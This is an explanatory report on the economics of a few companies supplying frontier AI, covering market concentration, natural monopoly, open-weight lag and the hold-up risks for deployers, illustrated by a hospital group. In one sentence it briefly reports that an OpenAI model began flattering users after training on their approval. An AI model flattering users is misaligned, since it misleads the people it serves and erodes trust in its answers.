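# How Organisations and Governance May Change if a Few Companies Supply Frontier AI

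## What it means for a few companies to supply frontier AI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. It can write software, read long documents and carry out extended tasks with little supervision. Training one takes so much money and computing power that only a handful of companies do it, and everyone else buys from them. A provider is a company that trains frontier models and sells or grants access to them. A deployer is an organisation that builds a provider's model into its own work or products. Deployers include banks, ministries, hospitals and many of the software firms that sell to them.

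Frontier capability is what the strongest models can do and weaker ones cannot, and much of it becomes ordinary within a year or two. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the price of a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best of 2023, fell about sixty-fold in 45 months. So the claim that a few companies supply frontier AI applies only to the most capable models at any given time.

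People disagree about which models count as frontier models. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training, and the EU's AI Act set a lower one. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories use pretraining loss to limit their own pace. This loss reflects how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. In reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's loss curve, with some reservations. Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ in the abilities customers pay for.

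Suppose a group of six hospitals uses one provider's model for two jobs. In the emergency departments, a nurse enters a new patient's complaint, pulse and blood pressure, and the model proposes how urgently a doctor should see the patient. After the visit, the same model turns the staff's notes into an entry in the patient's record. The nurse can overrule the proposal and a doctor signs the record, but the group can no longer do its ordinary work using only its own staff and equipment.

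### The four layers of supply

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers. The bottom layer is chips. Nvidia designs the leading ones, TSMC of Taiwan makes them, and ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only company that builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The second layer is cloud computing, warehouses of computers that customers rent over the internet, chiefly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The third is models, together with the data that goes into them and the means of accessing them. The top layer is applications, the programs that people see.

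In their illustration, a user types a question into ChatGPT, an application, which passes it to GPT-4, a model. GPT-4 runs in Microsoft's cloud, which uses chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made. The hospital's triage screen is also an application, and the nurse who uses it depends on the model, cloud and chips underneath it.

The same company can operate in several layers. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computing, trains models and sells applications. The specialist model companies control much less of the infrastructure they depend on. The best guess of Epoch AI, a research group, is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, when perhaps 16 million were running worldwide.

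The model layer matters most here. Narechania and Sitaraman find heavy concentration in chips and cloud computing as well, and switching cloud companies is expensive, but rented computing does much the same thing whoever owns it. A model is less replaceable, because a hospital that switches models may get a different answer about the same patient.

### Renting a model and holding one

Providers mostly keep their best models private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets one program use another. When the nurse presses the button, the hospital's software sends the provider a request containing the patient's details and some standing instructions. Computers under the provider's control run the model and return an answer. The hospital never receives the model itself, which is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, set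 during training.

Most of the provider's power over the service comes from processing each request on its own system. The provider can swap in a new version, add a filter, raise the price, ration requests or close the account between one patient and the next. A contract may forbid some of these changes or require notice of them, but it mostly gives the hospital a claim afterwards, which doesn't restore the model at the triage desk that night. In a recent case, access to two models stopped when they were suspended in June 2026.

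A provider can disrupt a hospital's work without acting in bad faith. If it replaces the model with a better one, the new version may be more accurate on average but still rank some complaints differently, so a hospital that tested the old version has to test again. Someone at the provider who has never heard of the hospital might also tighten a safeguard against questions about poisons, for good reasons, and cause the emergency department's queries about overdoses to fail.

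AI companies can also depend on other organisations for data. Narechania and Sitaraman describe Google's controversial deal with the Ascension hospital system for access to patient records, which Google wanted for training diagnostic and other medical AI. A hospital can therefore supply AI companies as well as buy from them, and the terms on which it supplies data are separate from the price it pays to use their models.

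The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. A hospital group can download the model, install it on its own or rented machines and test it. If the group tests the model in March, it can still be running exactly the same model in December, whatever has happened to the developer in between.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by experts whom more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated, describes releases of open-weight models as irreversible, partly as a warning. Bad actors can remove a published model's safety protections, and no one can recall the copies. This complicates the hope that open weights will solve the problem of dependence. A hospital that uses one of these models is safe from a withdrawal because nobody can withdraw the model,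 even when it should be withdrawn.

An organisation that holds a model's weights still depends on developers in other ways. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The hospital could run and adjust such a model but not rebuild it, and it would have to wait for a developer to release a better one. Licences can also restrict who uses a model. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires Meta's approval for any application with more than 700 million users. A future rival to Meta might reach that number, though no hospital group will.

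Open models can also take more work to run. In a survey of developers that Mozilla published with the research firm SlashData, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to the tooling rather than the models' ability. Closed services also tend to include compliance with HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, which may matter more to a hospital than several points on a benchmark.

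A deployer can also rent an open-weight model from a company that specialises in hosting them. This is already a large business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day in August, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. A host can raise its prices or cut a customer off, just as a provider can, but the customer can get the same model from another host.

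### The providers at the end of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in frontier AI, and xAI and Meta also train large models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index to compare models over time. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model on that index, at 368.

Ownership has been changing quickly. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Public benefit corporations are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO, and early trading briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that the underwriters had exercised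 their full option to buy extra shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX went public in June and raised $75 billion. Musk holds 84% of its votes by the figures in Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and SpaceX is in merger talks with Tesla, his car company. Parekh reckons that Musk could have about 74% of the votes in the combined firm if his special shares carry over. OpenAI has yet to list and is preparing to do so in 2027; Microsoft has long been one of its main investors. Google's models come from its laboratory Google DeepMind, and Google's parent, Alphabet, is a listed company. So is Meta.

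Twice in six months, a share sale at one of five companies changed whom the provider's managers have to satisfy, though neither sale would have changed any of the hospital group's contracts.

Chinese developers lead in open-weight models. Raschka measures how far an open model trails proprietary ones by counting the days since a public proprietary model first matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open model, but the passing days had increased its lag to 93. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A hospital that cannot or will not run a Chinese model therefore faces a gap of about six months instead of three.

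Estimates of how far open-weight models lag vary with the measure used. Mozilla's estimate in September was a little over four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured only computer security and found a longer lag. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so all these figures measure the lag behind models on sale, and the lag behind the best existing models could be greater.

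How much a lag of a few months matters depends on the job. Cloutier and colleagues judge that models such as Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. For summarising a hospital visit, a model from last spring may be good enough. It is less clear how much the lag matters for work that needs expert judgement. On a test of professional knowledge work that Mozilla cites, Anthropic's Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. That lead is real but modest, and implies that Fable 5 would win about 63 of every 100 head-to-head comparisons. It is unclear whether rivals this close are enough to hold down prices, and the answer could differ between hospital triage and record-keeping.

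### Form, governance and where change can happen

Organisational form is the kind of body that does the work and where its boundary lies. Governance structure covers who makes decisions, who can overrule them, and who is owed an explanation for them. The two are easy to confuse because a reorganisation often changes both.

When the hospital group moves triage onto the model, its form changes, because part of a judgement that nurses used to make now happens in another company's system. Its governance stays the same on paper. The board still meets, the medical director still answers for clinical standards, and patients still complain to the same office. But the medical director could once ask a nurse why a patient had waited four hours, and could retrain the nurse if the reason was poor. For the part of triage the model now handles, the director can only open a support ticket with the provider.

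Among providers the contrast runs the other way. Anthropic and SpaceX are both listed companies that sell access to models, so in form they look alike from where the hospital stands. In SpaceX one man holds most of the votes. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose mission is to keep the company's actions directed at the long-term benefit of humanity. If either company decided to retire the model under the triage desk, the list of people able to stop it would be quite different. (A public benefit corporation sits awkwardly across the distinction: it is a legal form, but what sets it apart is a rule about what directors must weigh.)

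Change in either respect can begin with the buyers. Anthropic's (2026) research agenda for its in-house institute includes two open questions about industrial organisation. One is what happens if three people can do what once took 300. The other is what happens if knowledge instead becomes easier to centralise and firms grow larger, with more reason to watch their workers systematically. The hospital group, for example, could let each emergency department run itself with a tiny records staff, or it could move triage for all six hospitals into one central room and monitor every nurse's departures from the model's advice.

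Providers can also change, either voluntarily or under pressure from shareholders or the law. Anthropic says that its institute's work will shape company decisions and inform the Trust. A smaller change might be more useful to the hospital, such as a provider's internal rule that nobody may retire a model in clinical use without the consent of someone outside sales and research.

The remaining option is oversight by public bodies. A hospital's regulator can inspect its wards and files, but the company that supplies its AI is in a different industry and quite possibly a different country. A government could widen that regulator's remit, create a new regulator for AI providers, or supply a model itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that he foresees intelligence becoming "a utility like electricity or water". *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) examines which layers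 of the AI industry would warrant regulation as utilities, and which regulatory tools would suit each layer.

A change in one of these places affects what the others need to do. If the law required providers to keep an old version running for two years after replacing it, the hospital group could test the new one without rushing and might not need a second model as a backup. If no law requires this and no provider promises it, the group has to pay for extra staff and a second model to protect itself, and so does every other hospital in the same position.

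## Whether the supply of frontier AI tends towards monopoly

How much protection a hospital group needs from its contracts or the law depends partly on how many other providers it could use. Market power is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing most customers. A provider has little market power if a rival sells nearly the same model at nearly the same price, but a great deal if no other company's model can do the job, even if the industry has a dozen other companies.

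A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more. The definition concerns costs only, so it can fit a market where several firms are still fighting over customers. Economists write the condition as

C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

where C(q) is the cost of producing a quantity q. On the left, one firm produces everything. On the right, two firms split the same output and each pays its own costs. When the inequality holds for every way of splitting the output, economists call the costs subadditive.

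Suppose, for illustration, that developing a frontier model costs $10 billion, serving each unit of use costs another $1, and customers want 10 billion units. One firm can supply them all for $20 billion, or $2 per unit. If two firms share the market, each must develop its own model, so the total cost rises to $30 billion, or $3 per unit. With three firms, it rises to $40 billion, or $4 per unit. The extra spending gives customers only a choice of supplier.

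Buyers may not have a choice of supplier for long. If two of these firms sell identical models, each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less. They will keep undercutting each other until the price is close to the $1 cost of supply, and at that price neither recovers its $10 billion upfront investment. One firm therefore leaves the market or never enters it. The remaining firm can supply the market at the lowest possible cost, but it has no competitor to stop it from charging $5.

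In a bigger market, a second provider raises the total cost by a smaller percentage. With demand of 1,000 billion units, one firm would spend $1,010 billion and two would spend $1,020 billion. One firm is still cheaper, but only by about 1%, which most customers would gladly pay for an alternative. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) rests much of its case on this ratio between fixed cost and demand. It also points out that capacity matters. If a ping-pong ball factory is already full, a rival may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first factory's owner could.

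### How concentrated the market is

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, so a market at 3,000 is as concentrated as one with about 3.3 equal firms.

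The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates in *2026* (2026) that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on access to models through APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%. These three companies alone bring the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to 4,067, up from 2,770, and smaller firms would add little in either year. The market is now about as concentrated as one with two and a half equal-sized firms, compared with three and a half a year earlier.

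Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so some caution is warranted. The underlying survey reached nearly 400 American business decision-makers in September, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*. A survey a month earlier ranked the companies differently. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports which platforms businesses mainly use to run agents, programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly. Of the 162 businesses that named a main platform, 53 chose OpenAI's, 39 Google's and 18 Anthropic's.

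| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Index points from these three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API spending, 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | 40% | 27% | 21% | 2,770 |
| API spending, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% | 4,067 |
| Main agent platform, August 2026 (Marshall) | 11% | 33% | 24% | 1,786 |

The two surveys cover different products and count differently. A bank that spends $50 million counts a thousand times as much in Menlo's figures as a firm that spends $50,000, while Marshall counts each once. Spending is the better guide to who can finance the next model.

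Anthropic also leads in total revenue, though the figures are uncertain. Companies report a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's at about $81 billion. In October, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's at $50 billion, but Parekh was still using about $70 billion in late November. Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue is about 62% using Mills's figure and 54% using Parekh's.

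Both companies have grown so fast that any figures for them soon go out of date. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that their combined revenue run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and late August. Anthropic warned investors that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

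Epoch AI's figures show that the specialist model companies had less than a quarter of computing power at the end of 2025, much less than their share of revenue. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that OpenAI's computing spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Spending is an imperfect guide to capacity because the price of computing changes, but Anthropic at least is probably gaining share. It has also signed purchase and lease commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and EconoTimes reports that it expects to incur half of that by the end of 2030.

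Profit margins are more direct evidence of market power than a large market share. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly and put gross margins on API sales above 85%, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026). At an 85% margin, a customer pays nearly seven times what the provider spends on serving the request, but some of the difference has to pay for development. In the worked example, the single firm has a gross margin of 50% at its break-even price of $2 a unit. An 85% margin is therefore good evidence that the leaders have not undercut each other down to the cost of serving requests, but weaker evidence that they are overcharging.

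### Why supply might concentrate

The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman call the companies behind AI applications a small oligopoly, meaning a market with few sellers. Narechania had argued in 2022 that machine learning has natural monopoly characteristics even on a narrow economic definition. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra were more hesitant. *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of their paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes fierce competition in October 2024. Fourteen companies had models that beat the original GPT-4, and some observers thought the leading laboratories were barely covering their variable costs. Korinek and Vipra worried that the underlying economics would end this competition, and margins above 85% less than two years later suggest that at least the price war ended.

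Training corresponds to the $10 billion in the worked example. Korinek and Vipra put the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars and cited projections of a billion or more. Answering a question costs very little by comparison, so the average cost per question keeps falling as the model answers more questions, and Narechania concludes that the costs are subadditive. The same model can also edit text, write code and help with diagnosis. A provider that has already paid for the model can therefore enter another line of business cheaply, while a start-up that wants to sell only triage software would have to build a whole frontier model.

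A popular model also gives its owner more conversations to learn from. If this data improves the next version, the model attracts more users, who supply more data, and a small lead widens. The first company in a market gets this data before its competitors do. Korinek and Vipra add that users may stay with a familiar system out of inertia. They think such effects are weaker than on social media, where people join to reach each other. A nurse who uses a model, for example, gains nothing directly when another hospital picks the same one.

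Newcomers also need chips, and usually have to rent them from the owners of the big clouds. Siegler (2026) complains in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* that these owners also hold large stakes in the laboratories the newcomers would compete with. According to INET, the early leaders have already tied up much of the scarce computing, data and talent. Korinek and Vipra found that the computing used for frontier models had grown 4.1-fold a year for 15 years. At that pace, a company that can just manage a frontier training run this year would need about 17 times as much computing for one in two years.

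Companies that own scarce chips can still fall behind. SemiAnalysis blames Google's slide to fifth place partly on a deal to supply Anthropic with up to a million of Google's own chips, with no right to take them back. Google's own researchers then ran short of chips. If SemiAnalysis is right, controlling chips helps only a company that uses them well, and this part of the case for concentration is weaker than it looks.

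Korinek and Vipra's last mechanism could matter more than the others. A laboratory with the best model can use it to speed up research on the next one, and so keep pulling further ahead. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers get more done will also buy more computing for their experiments. Tadepalli counts this computing separately and puts AI's share below half. Rivals can buy computing too, so the smaller share makes it less likely that one laboratory will pull far ahead.

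A more ordinary explanation is also possible, that one laboratory adopted the other's technique a year later. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still running in November 2026, looks at each laboratory's own record on a capability index. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Adopting OpenAI's technique a year later would produce the same record. If a leader's own AI were compounding its advantage, OpenAI should have been hard to catch after 2024, but Anthropic overtook it. The data are sparse, as nostalgebraist acknowledges.

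### The argument that followers keep the market open

Goldstein and Salib set aside chips and cloud computing as separate markets and argue that the market for models is competitive and likely to stay so. They start with the industry's record, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the best model within two or three years. OpenAI's o3 cost $10 per million input tokens, and its more capable successor, GPT-5, cost $1.25 in August 2025. Two start-ups also overtook Google, which had seemed the obvious future monopolist in 2017 because it had just invented the transformer, the design underlying modern language models.

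One argument against a tendency towards monopoly is that the fixed cost of training is too small, relative to revenue, to shut anyone out. The estimates behind it are a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 and perhaps $5 billion for answering users' questions, compared with the roughly $13 billion that OpenAI was expected to earn in 2025.

More recent figures give less support to Goldstein and Salib's argument. 岳 reports Menlo's estimate that annual spending on model development is $102.5 billion in 2026, which is 58% of the $176.8 billion that businesses spend on using AI. Goldstein and Salib's training run was about 8% of OpenAI's revenue. The comparison is rough, because Menlo's figure covers the whole industry and includes work on models that have yet to earn anything. But a laboratory has to pay for failed experiments as well as the final run, and with those included the industry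 looks more like the worked example with 10 billion units than the one with 1,000 billion.

Their main argument is that matching the best model on the day it comes out is enormously expensive, but matching it six months later is cheap. One reason is that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. Another is that capability rises only slowly with computing, following a power law, so a company that settles for a slightly less capable model can save most of the money. If the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century, they argue, a second line would soon have cost so little that the first company's head start would hardly have mattered.

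Over six months, the halving reduces a follower's costs less than Goldstein and Salib's argument suggests. If costs halve every eight months, a model that cost $10 billion to train would still cost a follower about $5.9 billion six months later, and $1.25 billion after two years. Their leading example also covers a lag much longer than six months. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model for just over $5 million in late 2024, while OpenAI had spent over $100 million on GPT-4. But GPT-4 was about 21 months old by then. V3 also came close to OpenAI's newer GPT-4o. That is the relevant comparison for a six-month lag, but Goldstein and Salib give no training cost for GPT-4o.

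Critics of the $5 million figure add that it omits the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that the research is now done, so anyone can build a model as good as V3 for about that price. This is a fair point about V3, but somebody has to pay for the research behind each new advance.

Small followers may also be unable to copy all of the leader's gains. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his invented example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power could learn the technique and still benefit less from it.

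Even so, other companies do follow the leaders. Raschka measured a 64-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release, which is shorter than the lag Goldstein and Salib claimed. This is the best evidence for their position, regardless of what the model cost to develop.

Their answer on user data depends on how developers now improve models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or code, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Progress comes from designing good problems and virtual environments for practice, and ordinary users' conversations matter little. Too much training on users' approval can do harm, as OpenAI found when one of its models began flattering users.

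Data that Anthropic published in December support Goldstein and Salib's argument. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly identical scores for the first stage of training, on text, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Goldstein and Salib allow that user data could matter again for work that no virtual environment can imitate well, such as an electrician's. Emergency triage might be another example. Virtual environments also cost money to build, so a provider that no longer needs the most users may still need one of the largest research budgets.

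Goldstein and Salib also defend some market power. A firm that expects rivals to copy its inventions immediately has little reason to invent, which is why patents exist. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, found that innovation peaks somewhere between monopoly and competition so fierce that no firm makes a profit. Goldstein and Salib think the AI industry may be near that point, with about four firms at the frontier and followers close behind, so they oppose price regulation. Their argument depends on the frontier firms' profits being temporary, so it would offer little reassurance to customers of a single provider whose rivals were not catching up.

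### Whether a few months' lag matters to the buyer

An older model may be good enough for the hospital group's record-keeping, but if the staff who protect those records use a six-month-old model, it could be a poor defence against a hacker with a new one.

Businesses' purchases suggest that many of them think the difference is worth paying for. According to Menlo Ventures, open-weight models handle 19% of the tokens that American businesses use but receive only 4% of the spending. 岳 puts the average price per million tokens at $0.13 for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. So businesses get about four-fifths of their tokens from models that cost, on average, more than five times as much. Some of them are paying for compliance or convenience, and many closed models are far behind the frontier. But TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that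 Anthropic took more revenue than any competitor in July 2026 even though its tokens cost more. Its customers probably thought its models were better, since they could have paid less elsewhere.

A six-month lag is also a larger gap in capability than it used to be. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that, on its measure, frontier progress became 90% faster in April 2024. At the newer pace, a follower six months behind trails by about as much capability as one eleven months behind would have before.

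Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, argued in June that a laboratory recovers a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors appear and margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). He was objecting to government restrictions on who could use new models, since each week of delay shortens that period.

If a provider had six months to recover $10 billion before rivals caught up (these numbers are again invented), it would have to earn about $1.7 billion a month above the cost of serving. If rivals caught up in three months, it would have to earn $3.3 billion a month. Anthropic, with revenue of nearly $7 billion a month, could conceivably do that, but a newcomer with a tenth of the customers could not, even with an equally good model. Fast copying therefore shortens the time for which anyone can overcharge for a given model, but it may also reduce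 the number of companies that can afford to develop the next one. Goldstein and Salib emphasise the first effect and say little about the second.

A buyer who always needs the best model doesn't benefit much from copying. By the time a cheap rival matches the buyer's current model, a better one is on sale at full price and the buyer has to switch to it. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) makes the same point from the investor's side, observing that each model becomes a commodity but a laboratory that stays ahead can keep earning. Such a buyer needs at least two providers at the frontier at once. It had them in late November, since Parekh gives Anthropic and OpenAI equal scores for their models.

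Anthropic appears to have reached the frontier without the largest training runs, which bears on whether more companies could join the leaders. Kaplan, its chief science officer, reported in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He credits rapid progress in algorithms. The largest known estimate, according to Our World in Data, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The seven largest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, though about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate.

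According to a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an online discussion of the announcement, the statement covers most of the year's models, so the strongest, such as Fable, may have used more.

Several companies can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which may help competition, but less so if the advantage lies in methods that only the leaders know. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), but it cannot check because laboratories keep such figures secret. Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and SemiAnalysis lists several who left Google for OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks. But finding new methods takes a great many experiments, which require computing power. The barrier to entry may therefore have moved from the final training run to the research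 before it, where outsiders cannot tell how much they would need to spend and a single large investment would not be enough.

### Three markets that could follow

The evidence fits three different futures, and each would leave the hospital group in a different position.

One provider could pull ahead and stay there, most plausibly because its models speed up its own research faster than rivals can follow. Anthropic's share of API spending rose from 40% to 55% in a year, as it would at the start of such a lead. But Google's share fell from 21% to 9% in the same year, even though it had money, data and chips of its own, which is a reason not to assume that Anthropic's rise will continue. If there were one leader, the hospital group could bargain over triage only by threatening to switch to a worse model, and the provider would know how much worse that model was.

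Alternatively, a stable group of two or three companies could share the frontier. Only they would have enough customers to pay for each new model in the months before others copied it. Of the possible outcomes, this one is closest to the market for the strongest models at the end of 2026. A hospital group that had already tested a second provider's model could credibly threaten to leave. Prices might still stay high, because with so few competitors, each company can watch the others' prices and see that a price war would hurt them all, without any agreement between them.

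In the third market, competitors soon copy each new frontier capability and within months sell it for little more than the cost of serving it, so no provider can raise its price for long. But if copies arrive before a laboratory has recovered its costs, it may spend less on research into the next advance, or keep its best model for its own products and sell access only to older ones.

The hospital group may already be buying in two of these markets. Several open-weight models can turn notes into a record, so the group can compare prices for that job. If triage needs the strongest model available, the group has two or three sellers to choose from.

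## How organisations that depend on a provider may reorganise

When a hospital group hands part of triage to a provider, it starts buying a judgement that its own nurses used to make under its managers. Since Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why firms exist if markets can coordinate production, economists have argued about what an organisation should do itself and what it should buy.

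Coase's answer was that using a market takes time and effort, because a buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. One long contract saves some of that bargaining, but the buyer seldom knows years ahead exactly what it will need. Employment avoids this problem. In return for a wage, the employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits, and the employer decides the details later, such as which patients a nurse will see.

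Managing people also costs money, and the cost of organising each extra task tends to rise as a firm grows. A firm therefore expands until doing one more task itself would cost as much as buying it. Coase noted that most inventions change both the cost of organising work within a firm and the cost of using the market. If the telephone reduced the cost of using the market more, firms would shrink; otherwise they would grow. An AI model could also have either effect, since it can draft a contract with a supplier but can also help one manager keep track of six emergency departments.

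Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, argued that a buyer and seller can come to depend on each other even if several suppliers competed for the first contract. The buyer and the winning supplier may build special equipment or learn skills that would be worth little with anyone else, and soon each has only one practical partner. The skills can matter as much as the equipment. Williamson cites a Hungarian factory that imported a machine for blowing light bulbs and went a whole year without making one flawless bulb, while an identical machine was working well in Germany. In a Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) concluded that simple contracts usually work well for generic goods, but that the advantage shifts towards doing the work in-house as the two sides become more dependent on each other.

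Grossman and Hart (1986) argue in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that buying a troublesome supplier changes who decides whatever the contract leaves open. It doesn't make the supplier's former owner, now an employee, any less self-interested. Suppose a publisher has a contract with a printer for one print run, and the book sells out. The owner of the press decides whether to print more, and can charge for agreeing. If the publisher bought the press, it would gain that power, but the printer's manager would lose it and have less reason to put effort into the business. Ownership should therefore go to the side whose effort matters more.

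When a hospital group uses an AI model to triage patients, the provider owns the model's weights, so it decides matters the contract leaves open, such as whether next year's version must rank chest pains as this year's does. The group can't buy Anthropic, but it can own some of the assets it uses with the model. Grossman and Hart observe that an independent insurance agent owns the client list, while an employed agent does not. The group's equivalent is probably its test cases and its record of when nurses overruled the model and how those patients fared. If the group keeps these only inside the provider's product, it will have trouble using them to judge another provider's model.

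### How hold-up works

Hold-up means imposing worse terms on a partner who has already made investments that are useful only in that relationship. The standard example is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors. Klein (2009) explains in *Asset Specificity and Holdups* that once Fisher had invested in equipment specific to General Motors, the carmaker could in principle demand a lump sum or lower prices and so take part of the equipment's value. The hospital group is exposed in the same way as Fisher, although it is the buyer rather than the supplier.

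Invented figures make the steps easier to follow.

1. Two providers offer equally good models for $2 million a year, or $6 million over three years. The group expects either model to save it $15 million in that time.
2. The group chooses one and spends $6 million connecting it to patient records, training staff and checking its proposals against old cases. It now expects to come out $3 million ahead.
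3. Most of this work suits only the chosen model. To use the rival's, the group would have to spend $5 million again.
4. The provider retires the version in the contract and offers its successor at a higher price. The rival still charges $6 million, but moving would bring the total to $11 million, so the group does better to stay at any price below that.
5. If the two sides split the $5 million difference, the group pays $8.5 million and its gain falls from $3 million to $0.5 million. At a price just under $11 million it loses nearly $2 million on a project that it would have turned down at the start.

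The group may also invest less because it expects this. Suppose another $1 million of training would bring $1.6 million in benefits, but only with this provider's model. If the group expects to lose half the benefit in the next negotiation, it would get back only $0.8 million, so it leaves its nurses only partly trained. Klein counts this weaker incentive to invest among the economic costs of hold-up. Patients would bear some of the loss, which wouldn't appear on any invoice.

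A provider with thousands of customers and a public price list can't easily impose worse terms on one hospital group, and other customers would notice if it tried, so deliberate hold-up is less likely than one might infer from the figures. But Williamson's buyers and sellers restrain each other because both have something to lose, and the provider has spent almost nothing on this particular hospital group. It can also raise its list price for everyone, and the customers who have fitted their work most closely to its model will be the least able to leave.

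The group could partly protect itself by negotiating a contract that caps the price of successor versions or requires long notice before the provider retires a version. Williamson adds that an arbitrator can suit long contracts better than a court, because arbitration is based on the assumption that the two sides will go on working together. These options are of little use to a customer too small to negotiate beyond the standard terms.

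### Smaller firms and larger ones

Coase mentions that a weaver in the Lancashire cotton industry could rent power and a workroom and get looms and yarn on credit. A small firm that rents a frontier model is in a similar position. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that AI agents could make it cheaper to find suppliers, negotiate with them and enforce agreements, which would make the efficient firm smaller. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies the idea to customers in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, who used to buy ready-made packages because connecting separate products cost more. If agents can connect the products, customers will pay extra only for the parts that remain hard to assemble.

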